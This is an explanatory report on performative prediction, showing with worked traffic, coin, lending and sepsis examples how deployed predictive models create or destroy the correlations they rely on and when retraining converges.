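# How deployed models change the populations they predict: feedback loops that create and destroy correlations

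## What it means for a model to change the correlations it relies on

A predictive model uses patterns in past records to turn known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals which patients will return, and navigation apps how long a road will take to drive. The known facts are the model's features (X), and the quantity it estimates is the outcome (Y). A correlation is any statistical link between a feature and the outcome that helps with the estimate, whether or not the feature causes the outcome.

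Deployment begins when people or other software start to act on a model's estimates. Their actions can change what happens next, including the outcome the model predicts. Correlations in the old records may then weaken or vanish, and new ones may appear. If the changed data are later used to evaluate or retrain the model, the process is a feedback loop.

Commuters in a hypothetical town drive home by either the motorway or River Road. The makers of a navigation app have records of 200 evenings, with one feature (whether traffic on River Road was light or heavy at 5:00) and one outcome (whether the road had jammed by 5:30). The road jammed on one in five evenings when traffic at 5:00 was light, and on four in five when it was heavy. The app therefore forecasts a clear road when traffic at 5:00 is light, and recommends River Road. The forecast is good when a dozen people use the app, but when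 most of the town uses it, the recommendation sends enough drivers to River Road to jam it.

### A fixed world, and the ways it can move

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the training records and all future cases come from one fixed probability distribution, D. Training searches for the model with the lowest average error on D, without letting D depend on which model is chosen. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the theory of predictions that influence what they predict, traces this omission to the field's roots in pattern recognition. The assumption does little harm in weather forecasting, since rain does not respond to a forecast of rain, but commuters do respond to traffic forecasts.

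Drift is the general name for a change in the distribution over time. A joint distribution of features and outcomes factors into two parts,

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X),

where P(X) describes which cases appear and P(Y|X) describes how often the outcome follows a given feature. A change in P(X) alone is covariate shift. Suppose the app persuades some commuters to leave work early, so that traffic at 5:00 is light on 75 evenings in 100 where it used to be light on 50. If the old link still holds, the app's rule is as good as ever on each kind of evening.

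A change in P(Y|X), called concept shift, seriously harms predictions. Light traffic at 5:00 no longer predicts what it used to, so the rule is wrong even on evenings that look exactly like those in the training records.

The overall frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can also change, but only if P(Y|X) or the mix of cases changes, because P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the cases that appear. In the early-leaving example, jams fall from 50 evenings in 100 to 35 (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) and the correlation coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.54, although the link has not changed. An analyst who sees fewer jams therefore has to find out whether the mix of evenings or the link changed. Statisticians reserve the term label shift for the special case in which P(Y) changes while the distribution of features within each outcome stays the same.

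Any of these changes can come from outside the model. A new housing estate can put more cars on River Road, or roadworks can close a lane, with or without the app. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, calls this exogenous drift, or outside drift, and distinguishes it from endogenous drift, or model-made drift, which results from the model's own use. In its medical examples, an ageing population is outside drift, whereas a triage model that alters which patients arrive causes a model-made covariate shift. A readmission model causes a model-made concept shift when its high-risk predictions prompt follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital.

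The right remedy for drift depends on its cause. Roadworks end regardless of what the app does, but drift that the app causes will change with the next version of the app, so fitting a new model to the new data may cause another change. Both kinds of drift can leave identical counts in a log, and the usual drift detectors compare older data with newer data without identifying why they differ.

### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

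A prediction is self-defeating if using it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if using it makes that outcome more likely. One app can make both kinds of prediction. Suppose the app still forecasts jams on River Road, and also predicts which road each driver will take and pre-selects that route on the screen. Drivers who live north of the river slightly prefer River Road, and those who live south of it slightly prefer the motorway. The counts here are invented, and each row covers 100 evenings or 100 drivers.

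| Prediction | Feature | "Yes" before the app | "Yes" after the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will River Road jam? | Light traffic at 5:00 | 20 | 50 |
| Will River Road jam? | Heavy traffic at 5:00 | 80 | 50 |
| Will the driver take River Road? | Lives north of the river | 60 | 90 |
| Will the driver take River Road? | Lives south of the river | 40 | 10 |

The jam forecast removes the correlation it relies on. The app fills River Road by sending drivers there on light evenings and empties it by sending them away on heavy ones. The correlation between the 5:00 reading and the jam falls from 0.60 to zero, and the forecast's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The route prediction strengthens its correlation because most drivers accept the pre-selected road. The correlation between address and route rises from 0.20 to 0.80, and accuracy rises from 60% to 90%.

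Nothing else in the table changes. The numbers of light evenings, total jams, and drivers on each road are the same as before, so both changes are pure concept shift. Judged on accuracy alone, the route prediction would look like the better piece of engineering, but the app has mostly made drivers alike and has learned nothing new about what they want.

A jam model retrained on the new evenings gives the 5:00 reading no weight and makes the same forecast every day. Drivers then have no reason to switch roads, so the old correlation comes back. A retrained route model learns a much stronger correlation than the original did and pre-selects with more confidence. Both patterns are familiar in real systems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use traffic forecasts as their example of a self-defeating prediction. Their example of a self-fulfilling one is video recommendations, which viewers click because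 a platform displays them prominently.

### The idea before machine learning

The vocabulary for predictions that change their own outcomes is older than the models this report covers. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told a parable about the Last National Bank, which was solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money. The withdrawals ruined the bank and made the rumour true. Merton observed that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. His definition was narrower than current usage because it required the prophecy to be false at the outset. In a footnote, he also named the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails, but he did not pursue the idea.

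Merton applied the self-fulfilling prophecy mainly to racial prejudice, where his argument concerned a correlation between race and strikebreaking. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs except the ones employers offered during strikes, so anyone who checked would have found them breaking strikes. As evidence that exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. Those industries may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is the right kind of test because it shows whether the correlation survives a change in the decision.

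Economists had a bleaker worry. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public forecast can take its own effect into account, and Herbert Simon made a parallel argument about election forecasts in the same year. Write ŷ for the published forecast and R(ŷ) for the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast comes true if

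ŷ = R(ŷ).

Such a number must exist if outcomes stay within a bounded range and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. In one dimension, this can be proved by plotting R inside a square, with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

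Suppose that announcing a 10-minute journey on River Road attracts enough drivers to make the trip take 22 minutes, while announcing 30 minutes deters enough to make it take 12. If the actual time R(ŷ) changes linearly with the announced time ŷ between these points, then R(ŷ) = 27 − ŷ/2, and only an announcement of 18 minutes comes true. If the response is not continuous, there may be no correct announcement. For example, none exists if every driver takes the road when the app announces less than 20 minutes, making the trip take 25 minutes, and avoids it otherwise, making the trip take 10.

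The result refutes the claim that public forecasts of human affairs must fail, but it is of limited help to a forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding the right number requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that forecasters may never know it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

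Palacio-Vera also offers a simple account of why some forecasts defeat themselves and others come true. The paper calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When people fully believe a forecast, hermits move away from the predicted outcome and trackers move towards it.

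In the 1970s the concern shifted from forecasts to policy. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, a schooling experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores might well have indicated general attainment under ordinary teaching, but they stopped doing so once contractors were paid by score.

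The best-known statement of this point is the economist Charles Goodhart's remark, about monetary targets, that a pattern in the data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities, rather than flukes, that depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. The River Road correlation was also genuine, since light traffic at 5:00 did predict a clear road as long as most drivers had no way of knowing about it.

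Robert Lucas's 1976 critique explains how a regularity can fail even if nobody cheats. A coefficient that economists estimate from past data reflects the decisions people made under the old policy. Under a new policy, people decide differently, and the coefficient changes. The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment, which some economists mistook for a stable trade-off that governments could exploit. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies these concerns to systems such as credit scoring. In its model, nobody has manipulated the training data, but the people scored later can manipulate theirs.

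### Where a decision re-enters the system

*A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes something missing from these older arguments, which is the part of a prediction system that the change passes through. It divides the system into a chain of steps. A person enters the system with real characteristics, which the system can measure only through features and, later, an outcome. A model computes a prediction from the features, and a decision follows. That decision can feed back into any step except computing the prediction, which gives five loops. The second and third columns below follow Pagan and colleagues, and the last applies each loop to River Road.

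| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | In the navigation app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Drivers with poor directions delete the app |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | After months on River Road, a driver comes to prefer it |
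| Feature | The measured features | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Following the app's advice raises a driver's count of River Road trips |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Diverted traffic jams the road |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from people who received loans | The app logs journey times only on roads it recommends |

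Some loops correspond clearly to one kind of drift, but others don't. A sampling loop mainly changes P(X), and an outcome loop changes P(Y|X). An individual loop can change both, because a person's real characteristics affect both the features and the outcome. The effect of a feature loop is easy to underestimate. If a reading changes while the person stays the same, that reading now belongs to a different mix of people, so its link to the outcome changes too. The model loop is unusual because it can distort only the records and leave the town's traffic unchanged.

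Several loops often run at once. Lending can involve all five, though which ones operate in a given case depends on what the decisions cause. Pagan and colleagues also advise against sorting loops into positive and negative. Engineers use "positive" for a loop that amplifies a disturbance, while other writers use it for a loop with welcome results. It is more useful to ask where the system settles and whether that outcome is desirable.

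Their simulations of a recommender system illustrate the difference. In one run, 1,000 users belonged to two groups of nearly equal size, and the second group was less interested in the recommended item. Users who received no recommendation left, and each replacement came from the first group with a probability equal to that group's current share of the platform. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, where it stayed. In another run, both groups had the same average interest, but the system initially underestimated the second group's by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature loop reduced this error to about zero over 50,000 steps, because each recommendation produced new evidence of what users liked. Since the researchers chose the rules of both simulations, the results show that a loop can skew a system or correct it, but not how often either happens in deployed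 systems.

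## The mathematics of a model that moves its own data

Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a single numerical forecast could come true once people reacted to it. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for every case, and it may fit the data imperfectly even when nobody reacts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the question to such models by dropping the assumption of a fixed data distribution and keeping the rest of ordinary machine learning. The paper founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed under the same main title.

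### The distribution map

The symbol θ stands for all of a model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The distribution map D(·) assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The mathematics is the same whatever causes the data to change, as long as the resulting distribution depends only on θ.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the error of model θ on one case z = (x, y), for instance as the squared difference between the prediction and y. Suppose that a model φ is in use and that an analyst tests another model, θ, on the data that φ brings about. The average loss of θ is

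Risk(θ, D(φ)) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ).

Ordinary training varies θ while the data stay put. Once deployed, however, a model meets the data that it brings about itself, so the relevant quantity is its performative risk,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable model meets a different condition, which is that no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model brings about. Retraining fits each new model to the data from the one before:

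θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

If θₜ is stable, this rule returns θₜ again. An organisation can therefore test for stability with the data it has, by fitting a fresh model and checking whether it beats the current one. The optimum is much harder to verify. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires comparing every model on the data it would produce if deployed, and data collected under one model do not show what data another would produce.

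### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads (Y = 1) with probability

½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the link between X and Y without any model, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The model's predicted probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. If X = 1 means living north of the river and heads means taking River Road, the coin example describes the app that pre-selects a route.

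Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Before deployment, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when X = 1, so ordinary training gives θ = 0.2. With that model in use, the frequency rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the forecast of 0.70 is already out of date. In general, the link in the data under θ is μ + εθ, and retraining fits exactly that number:

θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

Successive models have θ = 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and they approach μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, the stable model. To find the optimum, multiply out the squared error, which gives

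PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This curve is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The table also gives results for ε of the opposite sign, where forecasting heads makes heads less likely.

| Influence | Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | Actual frequency when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | Ordinary training | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| ε = 0.2 | Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
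| ε = 0.2 | Optimum | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |
| ε = −0.2 | Ordinary training | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.2260 |
| ε = −0.2 | Stable | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.2222 |
| ε = −0.2 | Optimum | 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.2214 |

With positive influence, the frequency of heads at X = 1 rises from 0.70 without a model to 0.75 under the stable model. If both values of X are equally common, the correlation coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.50. With negative influence, the fitted values alternate above and below their limit (0.2, 0.16, 0.168), the frequency settles at 0.667, and the correlation falls to 0.33. Retraining settles in both cases, so a model that has stopped changing may have either strengthened or weakened the correlation it relies on.

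### What a stable model is right about

Under the stable model with ε = 0.2, the forecast is 0.75 and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so an auditor who looked only at live data would find nothing wrong. Without the model, the coin would land heads 70% of the time. Measured against that frequency, the stable model has a risk of 0.2125, slightly worse than the 0.2100 of the model it replaced. Its live risk is 0.1875, lower than any model could have achieved before deployment, because the coin has become easier to predict.

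Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model even though a better one may exist. They also split performative risk into learning, which means fitting the current data, and steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. If an organisation replaces the stable coin model with the optimum, the loss on the existing data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because a forecast of 0.833 is too high for a frequency of 0.75. The exaggerated forecast then changes the data by making the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss to 0.1833.

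A variation on the coin shows how much the two kinds of model can differ. Let μ = 0, so that X has nothing to do with Y, let ε = 0.6, and let θ range from −0.5 to 0.5. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.6 each time, so it converges to θ = 0, a model that always forecasts 50% and has a risk of 0.25. But performative risk is ¼ − 0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so the stable model is the worst one available. One of the two best models has θ = 0.5. It forecasts heads with certainty whenever X = 1, and its influence makes that forecast come true 80% of the time. X carried no information about Y and became a good predictor only because the model used it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that earlier work had found other cases in which stable solutions maximise performative risk.

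Anyone judging by accuracy would prefer the optimum here, and anyone who thinks X should have no bearing on Y would prefer the stable model. The theory provides no basis for choosing between these views, because its loss function measures only prediction error. If a bank's high interest rates make default more likely, a stable model would correctly predict defaults that those rates helped cause, even though the borrowers might have repaid at lower rates.

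### When retraining settles

The coin settled because its response was mild. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where the three constants describe the population and the loss function:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the data they bring about differ by at most ε units. The difference between two distributions is the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one into the other, known as the earth mover's distance.
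- β is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of its loss with respect to θ changes by at most β. (The theorem puts the same limit on how fast the slope changes with θ.)
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which is the least amount by which it curves upwards. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, so the data determine the best model firmly.

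The proof compares two deployed models before and after one round of retraining. If their parameters start a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr, so at any θ the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεr. When a curve bends upwards at a rate of at least γ, changing its slope by at most βεr moves its lowest point by at most βεr/γ. One round of retraining therefore leaves the two models at most (εβ/γ)r apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round shrinks the distance, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. In the coin example, β and γ both equal 2, so the ratio is 0.2, and the successive models are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 away from the stable one.

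Perdomo and colleagues also showed that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss itself changes as a data point moves, so the two are close when ε is small. In the variation with μ = 0, the bound is too loose to rule out any model.

Retraining can fail when a small change in the model makes the outcome jump. Suppose the model predicts an outcome with a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Deploying 0 produces the outcome 1, so retraining gives 1, and deploying 1 produces the outcome 0, so retraining gives 0 again. The models alternate between 0 and 1, and each has a squared error of 1, the largest possible. No stable model exists, for the same reason that no correct announcement existed for drivers who all switched roads at 20 minutes, but there is an optimum at θ = ½, where the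 squared error is ¼.

The theorem needs each of its assumptions, including strong convexity. Without it, retraining may never settle, whereas in ordinary machine learning a loss that lacks it still leads to a best model, only more slowly. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining keeps jumping between −1 and 1 however small ε is, because a loss with no curvature is lowest at an end of the range.

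"Performative Prediction" also simulated lending with a real dataset of 18,357 people, in which applicants could alter three of ten features to improve their scores. Repeated retraining settled within a few rounds when the simulated response was weak and failed to settle when it was strong. Updating the model by one small step per round, instead of refitting it completely, also led to convergence when responses were weak, although none of the tested values of ε, the strength of the response, met the theorem's condition for that method. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

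The researchers had to choose ε themselves in that simulation. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. Building such a dataset would mean deploying many models on real people and recording what followed, which could be expensive or unethical, and it would cover only the models deployed. Retraining does not require knowledge of the map, but predicting whether it will converge requires at least an estimate of ε.

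Above the threshold, finding a stable model can be hard for any method, not just retraining. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with arbitrary payoffs. An efficient method for that problem is unlikely to exist. The result holds even for a squared loss and a linear response, but it describes the worst case for models with many parameters, so particular systems may be easy. An engineer could try to bring εβ/γ back below 1 by adding a penalty that increases γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

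### Strong feedback and stable signals

A penalty does less damage if part of the outcome never responds to the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, starts from that assumption. He also describes the model's influence through its predictions instead of its parameters, which is more realistic because people rarely see parameters. For a model f, the average outcome for cases with features X is

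αf*(X) + βf(X).

The function f* is the stable signal, α is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback (unrelated to the smoothness constant β in the theorem). In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long visitors watch a video, f* is the video's quality, and β is positive because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. The coin example fits the same formula if we measure forecasts from ½, with αf* = μX and β = ε.

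Suppose that the platform retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty, δf(X)², that pulls predictions towards zero. Without the penalty, the best prediction is the average outcome. With it, the best prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ:

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

This rule leaves only the model αf*/(1 + δ − β) unchanged, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that model by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges when |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty δ makes it converge for positive feedback of any strength.

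When β = 1.5, a change in the model's predictions changes outcomes by 1.5 times as much. Without a penalty, a model that starts at zero moves to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125 times αf*, and keeps growing. With δ = 3, the multiplier is 1.5/4 = 0.375, and the models move through 0.25, 0.344 and 0.379 times αf* towards 0.4αf*. A stable model also exists without the penalty, but it is −2αf*, which ranks the videos in reverse order. If the platform deployed it, the best videos would be ranked so low that people watched them least, as the model predicted. Retraining moves away from this model, so a platform wouldn't reach it by accident, but it shows that a stable model can still rank videos badly.

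The penalised model ranks the videos correctly but predicts the wrong values. When it predicts 0.4αf*, the actual outcome is αf* + 1.5 × 0.4αf* = 1.6αf*, four times the prediction. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. A correct ranking may be enough to order a list of videos, but a lender who sets interest rates from a predicted chance of default needs an accurate probability.

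Hardt's second method, for cases where only the order matters, rescales the whole set of predictions to the same overall size after every round. The ranking then converges to that of the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength, from any starting point except the exact reverse of the signal. If a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, the error, measured as the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal, shrinks by at least 10% per round. A model that starts unrelated to quality, at 90 degrees, could still be about 11 degrees away from the signal after 22 rounds.

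These results require a stable signal. If α is zero, the penalised model shrinks to zero when it converges, and the rescaled model keeps whatever ranking it started with. The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not respond to the model, and it need not be desirable. On a video platform, it could be video quality or viewers' steady preference for lurid thumbnails.

The ranking is also less reliable when feedback varies between items. In Hardt's formulas, the limit for each item is then its own signal divided by 1 + δ − β, with its own β. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and gains nothing from prominent display (β = 0), while another has a signal of 0.8 and a β of 1.5. With δ = 3, the model settles at 0.25 for the better video and 0.32 for the worse one. Retraining has converged and the result no longer depends on its starting point, but the model ranks the worse video first.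 Hardt extends the argument to language models retrained partly on generated text, where fresh human data serve as the stable signal.

### Measuring the feedback from two rounds of retraining

In Hardt's model, an organisation can learn β by watching its own models change. Subtracting one round's update from the next removes the stable signal and leaves

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = [β/(1 + δ)] (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

The ratio of two successive changes, multiplied by 1 + δ, is therefore β. In the coin example, θ moved from 0.2 to 0.24 and then to 0.248. The changes are 0.04 and 0.008, and their ratio is 0.2, the true value of ε. From this ratio, an analyst can recover the original link, 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and compute the stable model without waiting for retraining to reach it. This works even when retraining diverges. With β = 1.5 and δ = 3, the changes have a ratio of 0.375, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.5.

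The calculation assumes that the organisation observes whole populations. With samples of 10,000 coin tosses per round, the standard error of the second change would be about 0.006, almost as large as the change. More data can reduce that error but can't correct for drift in the environment. Suppose μ rises from 0.2 to 0.22 just before the last round, for reasons unrelated to the model. The last θ is then 0.268 instead of 0.248, the changes are 0.04 and 0.028, and the analyst estimates the feedback at 0.7 when it is still 0.2. If μ falls to 0.19 instead, the last change is −0.002 and the estimate is −0.05, which would indicate a mildly self-defeating prediction. Hardt shows algebraically that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, each change contains extra terms, so the ratio no longer isolates β unless the analyst knows something else about how they vary.

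### Memory, cutoffs and outside drift

All of this also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so that deploying the same model in March and in November would produce the same distribution. Li and Wai (2021) question this assumption in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, because a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history in response to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of a change in routing, while a lender may wait years for its data to settle.

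*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which computes the next distribution from the current model and the previous distribution. In one example, several groups learn about new models at different speeds, so one group reacts to the current model while another still reacts to one from several rounds ago. The equilibrium in this setting consists of a model and a distribution, where the population has stopped changing in response to the model and no other model fits that population better.

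Memory can prevent a loop from settling. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so the previous outcome counts twice, and the gap between successive models changes by a factor of 2ε each round. With ε = 0.6, the models are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on, growing without limit. Without the memory term, they would be 1, 1.6, 1.96 and so on, settling at 2.5. The condition in the original theorem would be ε below 1 here, but with memory ε has to be below ½. An organisation could also wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues found that, when groups lag behind one another, this reaches equilibrium in a similar number of rounds with less retraining.

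Smoothness is also doubtful in practice, because many organisations act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, so two students with almost identical scores can receive different treatment. The data as a whole can still change gradually if scores are well spread out, because a slight change in the model then moves only a few students across the threshold. If many students share nearly the same score, a slight change can move them all at once, as in the example that alternated between 1 and 0.

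Farina and Perdomo avoid the smoothness assumption by letting the organisation choose at random among the models it has trained. Their result applies to any "no regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight over time. They proved that a random mixture of the models such a method produces is approximately stable no matter how the population responds, which means that no single model would have a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture brings about.

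One method of this kind, for strongly convex losses, is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest round. In the alternating example, a model that starts at 0 then moves through 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7, approaching the optimum of ½. If it were retrained on only the latest round, it would alternate forever. The general result guarantees only stability, so it is lucky that the model converges to the optimum in this example.

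The remaining complication is outside drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model each round's data as a mixture. A share w comes from a distribution Pₜ that changes for outside reasons, and the rest comes from the distribution map:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − w)D(θ) + wPₜ.

Since only part of the data responds to the model, retraining can tolerate a stronger response. The condition becomes ε < γ/[(1 − w)β], so if half the data come from outside, the permitted sensitivity doubles. But there is no longer one stable model to converge to, because the stable model moves as Pₜ changes. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure the extra loss that retraining accumulates relative to the sequence of stable models. Their upper bound grows with the total distance those models move, so retraining keeps up with slow drift but may fall far behind when the environment changes sharply and often.

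An experiment tested this with credit records from 30,000 people, adding a simulated response to the model and a simulated outside group that did not respond to it. Giving the outside group more weight reduced the accumulated loss when that group stayed the same, but increased the loss when the group changed at random every round.

Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to this setting, and to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. They guarantee that no single fixed model would have done noticeably better, on average, on the data that actually arrived. The comparison takes those data as given, so it doesn't establish whether a different sequence of models would have made the population easier to predict.

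## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

In the coin example, the model affected the outcome directly, with an assumed strength ε. A medical risk score affects the outcome through a clinician, who reads the score and gives or withholds a treatment. The treatment changes what happens to the patient before anyone records the outcome. The strength of this loop depends on how often clinicians act on the score and how well the treatment works. Its direction depends on who gets the treatment. Treating the patients with the worst forecasts tends to make the forecasts wrong, while reserving treatment for patients with good forecasts tends to make them come true.

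### A model that looks worse because it helped

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give patients with high scores fluids and hydrocortisone, and some of those patients never develop dangerously low blood pressure.

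Suppose such a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50% of the flagged patients and 5% of the other 800 would develop low blood pressure. Treatment halves the flagged patients' risk.

| Measure | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 200 flagged | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| Cases among the 800 unflagged | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
| Total cases | 140 | 90 |
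| Risk ratio, flagged to unflagged | 10 | 5 |
| Correlation between flag and outcome | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Share of cases flagged in advance (sensitivity) | 71% | 56% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The last row gives the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which much of the medical literature uses to judge models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model separates the two groups.

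The model and the patients are the same in both columns. Treatment prevented 50 cases, and every measure of the model's accuracy got worse. A more effective treatment that cut the flagged patients' risk to 5% would prevent 90 cases and lower the AUC further, to 0.5, the same as for a model that flagged people at random.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced this decline with a published hospital model. They simulated extra treatment for flagged patients who had received none, then removed some of the adverse outcomes from the records. AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. In a second simulation, where the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the share of alerts that proved correct by about 65%. The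 share of unflagged patients who stayed well was unaffected, because the simulated model influenced care only through its alerts. In the table above, that share is 95% in both columns.

### Retraining on treated patients

Suppose the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 30%, and it now refits the model to the latest records. Those records show a risk of 25% in the group that the old model flagged. The new model therefore stops flagging these patients, clinicians stop treating them, and their risk returns to 50%. After the next retraining, the model predicts a risk of 50% for these patients and flags them again. Total cases alternate between 90 and 140 as long as the hospital keeps retraining this way.

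Pooling all past records helps only partly. The pooled risk starts at 50% and falls with each round of successful treatment until it reaches 30%. The model then excludes the group from treatment for one round. If the rounds are equal in size, the patients go untreated in one round out of five.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed this practice, which they call naive updating, in general terms. Let h(p) be the risk that results when clinicians act on a predicted risk of p. If a higher score always leads to more intervention, and more intervention always lowers the risk, then h slopes downwards and exactly one prediction equals the risk that results from it. Liley and colleagues proved that if h falls at least one-for-one at that point, retraining cannot settle on that prediction unless it starts there. Instead,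 the predictions tend towards alternating between two values. If interventions respond only mildly to the score, and risk responds only mildly to interventions, the predictions converge. The proof assumes that h is smooth, so it does not cover a hospital with a sharp cutoff, but the cutoff example oscillates in the same way.

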